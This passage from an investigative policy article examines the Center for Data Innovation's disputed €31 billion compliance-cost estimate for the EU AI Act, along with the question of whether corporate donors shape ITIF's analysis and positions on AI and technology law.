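Those last figures also conflict with the Commission's account. Its official told Tech Monitor that having to build a system from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case", and that most of these companies already had one and so would face no additional costs. Under the study's estimates, they would pay for upgrades, audits and documentation. All of these estimates rely heavily on figures from one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who based them on medical devices. Six of the 11 people who gave feedback at a workshop for the study considered his figures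 the most realistic.

The claim about profits assumes that a company with €10 million in turnover makes €1 million in profit. The study's highest cost for a company with 50 employees would then equal 32 percent of profits in the first year, and maintenance would equal about 7 percent a year after that. That is still a serious burden for a small company, and the Center could have made its case with those numbers.

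### Costs missing from both totals

Commission staff confirmed that the impact assessment left out the cost of quality management systems. According to ITIF's page, they said most companies making AI already had such systems and that including the cost would be "misleading". Mueller said his figure included this cost. The €400,000 figure does, but the €31 billion matches the cost of the five requirements alone, so it seems to leave out quality management too.

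The omission could be large. If 10,000 companies had to build a quality management system from scratch, at the study's estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 each, that would add between €1.9 billion and €3.3 billion. The figure of 10,000 is only illustrative, because nobody in the dispute gave a count of such companies. Barczentewicz and Mueller argued that the Commission considered only established firms, whereas a new technology should produce new firms that don't have such a system yet. Renda and colleagues agreed that the set-up cost might deter new entrants.

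The study also excludes outside legal advice, for which it found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour. It values staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at its workshop considered too low for AI specialists. Doubling that wage would raise compliance costs from 17 percent to at least 24 percent of a system's development cost. Mueller could reasonably have argued that €4.4 billion was an underestimate, but corrections would have to add more than €26 billion to reach the Center's total.

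Both totals also include only costs, and neither the Commission nor Mueller quantified the benefits. The Commission told Tech Monitor that legal certainty and public trust would encourage people to use AI. Mueller replied that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding European AI back.

### How the figure lasted

The Center kept using the estimate after CEPS explained the problem in September 2021. That December, Barczentewicz and Mueller repeated that the Act would cost "upwards of €30B". They acknowledged the complaint that the estimate applied high-risk costs too widely, but replied that critics had no evidence for the 10 percent figure. That criticism was fair, but it doesn't justify a figure of 100 percent.

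Mueller returned to the critics in 2022, in *A New Study Lays Bare the Cost of the GDPR to Europe's Economy* (the GDPR is the EU's data protection law). He accused them of denying that complex laws raise the cost of doing business. This misrepresents CEPS, which had called the costs of quality management "relevant costs, especially for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). His comparison with the GDPR was more useful. The Commission had predicted that the GDPR would save businesses €2.3 billion a year, but economists at Oxford later found that it had reduced the profits of affected companies by 8.1 percent on average. This is a good reason to distrust official forecasts of what a law will cost, but it doesn't fix the faulty multiplication behind the €31 billion estimate.

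Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, also used some of the Center's numbers when he asked for a new impact assessment in March 2022. *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022) did not cite the Center, but used its figures of 35 percent, €400,000 and 40 percent of profits. The sentence about the 35 percent is almost identical to Tech Monitor's account of Mueller's reply. Voss also wrote that a quality management system costs "at least €400,000", although the study gave that figure as the maximum.

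The five years that the estimate covered have passed without the predicted costs, because the EU adopted the Act only in 2024 and the main duties on high-risk systems had not taken effect by the end of 2025. The CEPS study was also wrong about the timing, since it assumed that the law would apply from 2022. There is therefore no record of actual spending to compare with either estimate.

A later industry estimate is much closer to the study's figure than to the Center's. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, puts the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, according to its director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is less than a third of the Center's €10.9 billion for 2025 and a little over twice the study's €1.5 billion. The estimate may not be independent of the study, because €3.3 billion is also the study's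 high estimate of the global cost of compliance in 2025.

Bonefeld-Dahl also says that a company with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. She cites the 2021 study for the lower figure, which matches its maximum for a company of that size with no quality management system. But many of the companies the article is about will have such a system. They make machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, and she says they already follow the world's strictest rules for their sectors. For the upper figure, she draws on a 2025 study by the German AI Association, whose numbers include €300,000 in annual operating costs and more than €200,000 for certification. If those numbers are right, the CEPS study underestimated the cost to small firms, and Mueller's €400,000 would look moderate.

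The €31 billion figure appears in the article's headline but not in its text. The Center hasn't withdrawn it. In July 2026, the claim that the Act "will cost the European economy €31 billion over the next five years" was still on the Center's page for Mueller's paper, with no correction.

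## Does the money shape what they say?

Money probably affects how widely ITIF and its Center for Data Innovation can spread their views more than it affects what their analysts conclude. ITIF's main critics have not shown that any donor dictated a finding, and ITIF has opposed positions that important donors held. But ITIF has published an admiring report on five of its donors without telling readers about the gifts.

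### The critics

Journalists and campaigners have complained since at least 2017 that ITIF's conclusions suit the companies that pay for it. That February, Gizmodo mocked an ITIF report that called technology journalism too pessimistic, and listed gifts to ITIF from four trade associations in the tax years 2011 to 2014. The wireless association CTIA gave $235,000, the cable association NCTA $220,000 and the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) $174,000. Including gifts from ITI, the fourth association, the total averaged about $207,000 a year, or roughly 6 percent of the $3.4 million that ITIF took in during 2015. NCTA opposed city-run broadband networks, and ITIF had criticised the "broadband populists" who wanted them.

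In *Moderate Democrats Back a Privacy Bill, Minus the Privacy* (The American Prospect, 2019), Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, wrote about a federal bill that Castro had supported. The bill would have overridden California's stricter privacy law. Its sponsor, Representative Suzan DelBene, was a former Microsoft executive and an honorary co-chair of ITIF's board. Moran also wrote that ITIF did not disclose its funding sources, but ITIF now names its larger donors.

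The Center's estimate that the EU AI Act would cost €31 billion brought the argument to Europe. Two days later, The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) named eight ITIF board members with industry backgrounds. Seven of them handled policy or government affairs at the time for Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Qualcomm and TSMC. The Next Web called the Center's maths "fuzzy" and "cherry-picked" but missed the mistake that CEPS later identified.

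SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, made the case most fully in *Innovation or irrelevance* (February 2026). It describes a network of think tanks, trade associations and consultancies that repeated the companies' central argument in Brussels, that regulation kills innovation. Its examples include the €31 billion estimate and an August 2022 report in which ITIF said that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the power of the largest platforms, favoured "precaution over innovation". SOMO also cites the Center's defence of data-driven advertising before a European Parliament vote on the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

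All of this shows that ITIF often agrees with its donors, but not why.

### ITIF's reply

ITIF told Gizmodo that it works like a newsroom, with "firewalls between advertising and editorial", and that contributors have no say in its analysis. It also said that no supporter provided more than a single-digit percentage of its budget. If that is still true, the five AI developers on the supporters list together provide less than half of the budget, though a dozen large donors could still cover all of it. Based on the public documents alone, the five developers' share could be almost 90 percent.

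The newsroom comparison is weak in one respect, because people from Amazon and ITI sit on ITIF's board, and advertisers don't usually sit on a newspaper's. A firewall could still protect individual analysts, but outsiders have only ITIF's word that it does.

ITIF was angrier with SOMO. It called the attempt to link funding with a lack of independence "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense", and accused SOMO of an ad hominem attack that evaded the substance of ITIF's work. It also denied that it would have reached different conclusions without technology companies' money. *SOMO alleges that Big Tech is distorting democracy* (Silva and Norigami, 2026) reports that none of the Big Tech companies replied to SOMO.

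ITIF is right that a funder's identity can't refute a finding. The €31 billion estimate is wrong because of how the Center calculated it, regardless of who paid for it. But most readers can't redo the arithmetic, and knowing who paid helps them decide how much checking a claim needs. Not even ITIF can test what it would have concluded without corporate money.

SOMO replied with a narrower claim than the one ITIF had denied. It accepted that each organisation may believe its own analysis, but argued that companies fund these groups because the analysis will mostly support the companies' positions.

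### Four ways money could matter

Critics often run several accusations together. They would leave different evidence.

| How money could matter | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|
| Donors dictate conclusions | Contracts, messages or staff testimony, and positions that change when a donor wants them to |
| Staff avoid offending donors | Missing criticism, and gentler treatment of donors than of similar companies |
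| Donors pick groups that already agree | Positions that are older than the gifts and stay the same as donors come and go |
| Money gives an existing view more reach | More staff, reports and events, and claims that spread further than they deserve |

### Dictated conclusions

SOMO's article cites former employees of ACT, an app-industry association that gets most of its funding from Apple, who told Bloomberg that Apple plays a dominant role behind the scenes in shaping ACT's positions. ACT denies this. The article offers no comparable evidence that funders dictate ITIF's positions, such as a former employee's account, a contract or a leaked message.

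ITIF has also disagreed with some of its supporters over major legislation. In 2011 Congress was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and a similar Senate bill, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA). The bills, which an earlier ITIF report had helped lay the foundation for, would have enlisted search engines, internet providers, payment companies and advertising networks against foreign websites dedicated to piracy. In ITIF's *PIPA/SOPA* (2011), Castro rejected the claim that they would "break the Internet", though he wanted Congress to target the enforcement measures more carefully and proposed an alternative to the most controversial part of SOPA. ITIF acknowledged that the bills conflicted with the positions of many of its supporters.

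Google alone faced five supporters of SOPA at a House hearing that November, as Lefkow reported in *Hollywood, Silicon Valley spar over online piracy bill* (2011). Google has listed ITIF among the groups it funds, although it may not yet have been a donor in 2011. ITIF's support for the bill is good evidence that internet companies did not control the group. It is weaker evidence about donors in general, because the MPAA, which also backed the bill, was among ITIF's donors in that period.

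AI laws raise the same difficulty because ITIF's donors disagree about them too. When House Republicans proposed a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, Omaar wrote in *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness* that "restraint" was the most powerful AI policy Congress could enact. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has 41 entries and apparently concerns the moratorium, though it names no bill and has no date. It includes Google (which funds ITIF through Alphabet) and three other ITIF funders, Meta, ITI and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA).

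Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic are missing from the Senate list. Their absence proves little about their positions, since ITIF is missing too, even though the Center publicly supported the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it.

Donors also differed over California's SB 53. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes Anthropic as an early proponent that would still prefer a consistent federal approach. Meta signalled soft support but warned about a patchwork of state laws, and industry lobby groups remained opposed. The Center objected mainly to a state passing such a law, and was more critical of SB 53 than Anthropic and Meta, which both fund ITIF.

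If the July 2026 supporters list covers the year to February 2026, Anthropic gave money to ITIF in the same year that the Center backed the moratorium and criticised SB 53. Castro's later article against slowing AI development also contradicted the view of Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic evidently doesn't dictate the Center's views on AI law, but the Center did take the position Google and Meta wanted on the moratorium.

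A harder test would be an issue on which ITIF opposes nearly all its technology donors. ITIF told SOMO that it has criticised major technology companies and supported reforms they didn't want. The closest example among its recent AI proposals is Castro's call for data centres to pay their fair share of electricity costs, but that would cost the companies far less than the construction moratoriums he opposes.

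### Staff avoiding offence

Self-censorship is harder to detect than dictation by donors, because the evidence is what analysts didn't write. A report about donors is a reasonable place to look for it. Aka (2025) argued in *Tip of the Iceberg* that critics overlook most of what Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft contribute to American innovation. All five are on the supporters list and probably donated in the fiscal year the report came out.

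Aka doesn't mention this connection in the introduction or the conclusion, though one sentence would have been enough to disclose it. The note about ITIF at the end calls it independent and nonpartisan and links to its website, where readers could find the list of supporters.

Much of the report's case is reasonable. Aka argues that these companies pay for long, risky research that other investors avoid, and that they publish much of it. Google DeepMind, for example, released 200 million predicted protein structures for free. She also acknowledges that profit drives the investment, and that their projects in poorer countries can't replace government aid, because the companies ignore unprofitable markets.

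But Aka presents some of the numbers in a way that favors the companies. She writes that the five companies spent $227 billion on research and development in 2024, more than the federal government's $172 billion. She explains only in an endnote that Amazon doesn't report research spending separately, and that the usual substitute, which includes servers and other costs, should be treated as an upper bound. If more than $55 billion of Amazon's figure was not research, the five companies spent less than the government. Aka elsewhere puts federal research spending at $208 billion, which would lower that threshold to $19 billion.

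She also writes that the $150 billion Amazon has committed to data centres over 15 years exceeds the government's annual research budget. But that total is smaller than both figures she gives for the budget, and it comes to $10 billion a year.

Both problems make donors look better, but an analyst who admires large technology companies could make the same mistakes without thinking about funding. It would help to know how ITIF treats similar companies that don't fund it, but the three other companies Aka names as having the same strengths, Cisco, Qualcomm and Nvidia, are also donors. That may be a coincidence, given how many of the largest American technology companies fund ITIF.

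This report and the Center's work on Europe also show a double standard. Aka wants policymakers to weigh the benefits of technology companies as well as the harms, but the Center's estimate for the EU AI Act counted the law's costs and none of its benefits. Both choices favour the companies, though they also fit ITIF's stated faith in innovation.

### Donors choosing groups that agree

ITIF's record best fits SOMO's explanation that companies fund groups whose analysis will support them. ITIF's main positions are old and fairly consistent. Before founding ITIF, Robert Atkinson worked on broadband, e-commerce and privacy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats. In 2018 he published *Big Is Beautiful*, a book attacking what its subtitle calls the myth of small business.

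ITIF has also long argued for federal preemption. Castro was already writing that "preemption is key" for privacy law in the period Moran criticised. ITIF asked Congress to preempt state AI laws in *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), more than seven months before the House proposed its moratorium. Even the copyright episode fits the pattern, since ITIF holds that intellectual property concerns should not "go by the wayside" on digital platforms and still lists an Indian court ruling on blocking piracy sites among its achievements.

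A donor who already likes ITIF's arguments doesn't need to dictate them. But even a long-held position could still reflect donors' influence, because ITIF had corporate donors almost from the start. Gizmodo cites a New York Times report from 2007, a year after ITIF's founding, that Cisco and IBM had donated. There is therefore no long period without corporate funding to compare with later years.

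A researcher could learn more by comparing ITIF's work before and after particular donors started or stopped giving. This is difficult because the supporters list covers only one year at a time, though archived copies might supply some of the dates.

If donors simply fund groups that already agree with them, ITIF's analysts can be entirely sincere and the funding can still distort the debate. Companies with a lot at stake in a law can pay for more of the analysis they agree with, so legislators hear that side more often than its arguments deserve. Something similar is presumably true of SOMO, whose funders must like its work. But a company may profit directly from defeating a law, which a charitable foundation rarely does.

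### Paying for reach

The money most visibly affects how much ITIF can do. Donations pay for most of its analysts, events and staff in Brussels. ITIF claims a good deal of influence for this work. It traces parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip making, to its own proposals, and says that an executive order on AI by President Trump reflected the Center's advocacy. These claims are hard to check, because other groups may have wanted the same things.

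News outlets put the €31 billion estimate in headlines, and it spread further than it deserved. Gizmodo complained in 2017 that many articles quote ITIF without mentioning its industry funding. Readers of such articles may think an independent expert has confirmed the companies' claims, when the companies help pay the expert's salary.

This is why friendly outside voices are valuable to companies. SOMO cites a leaked Google memo on the EU's platform laws. The memo set out a plan to "reset the political narrative" with help from academics, think tanks and transatlantic allies. SOMO doesn't show that the plan involved ITIF.

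ITIF is also a small part of a large lobbying effort. SOMO reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules in 2025. ITIF's reported spending in Europe in the year to February 2025 was about 0.5 percent of that, though this excludes its Washington staff's work on Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, written while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, blames the weakening of the law on years of direct pressure from companies, covert groups, tech-funded experts and a late push by the US government. These other influences make it hard to say what difference the Center made.

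Reach does not guarantee success either. Google, Meta, ITI and the Center for Data Innovation supported the moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.
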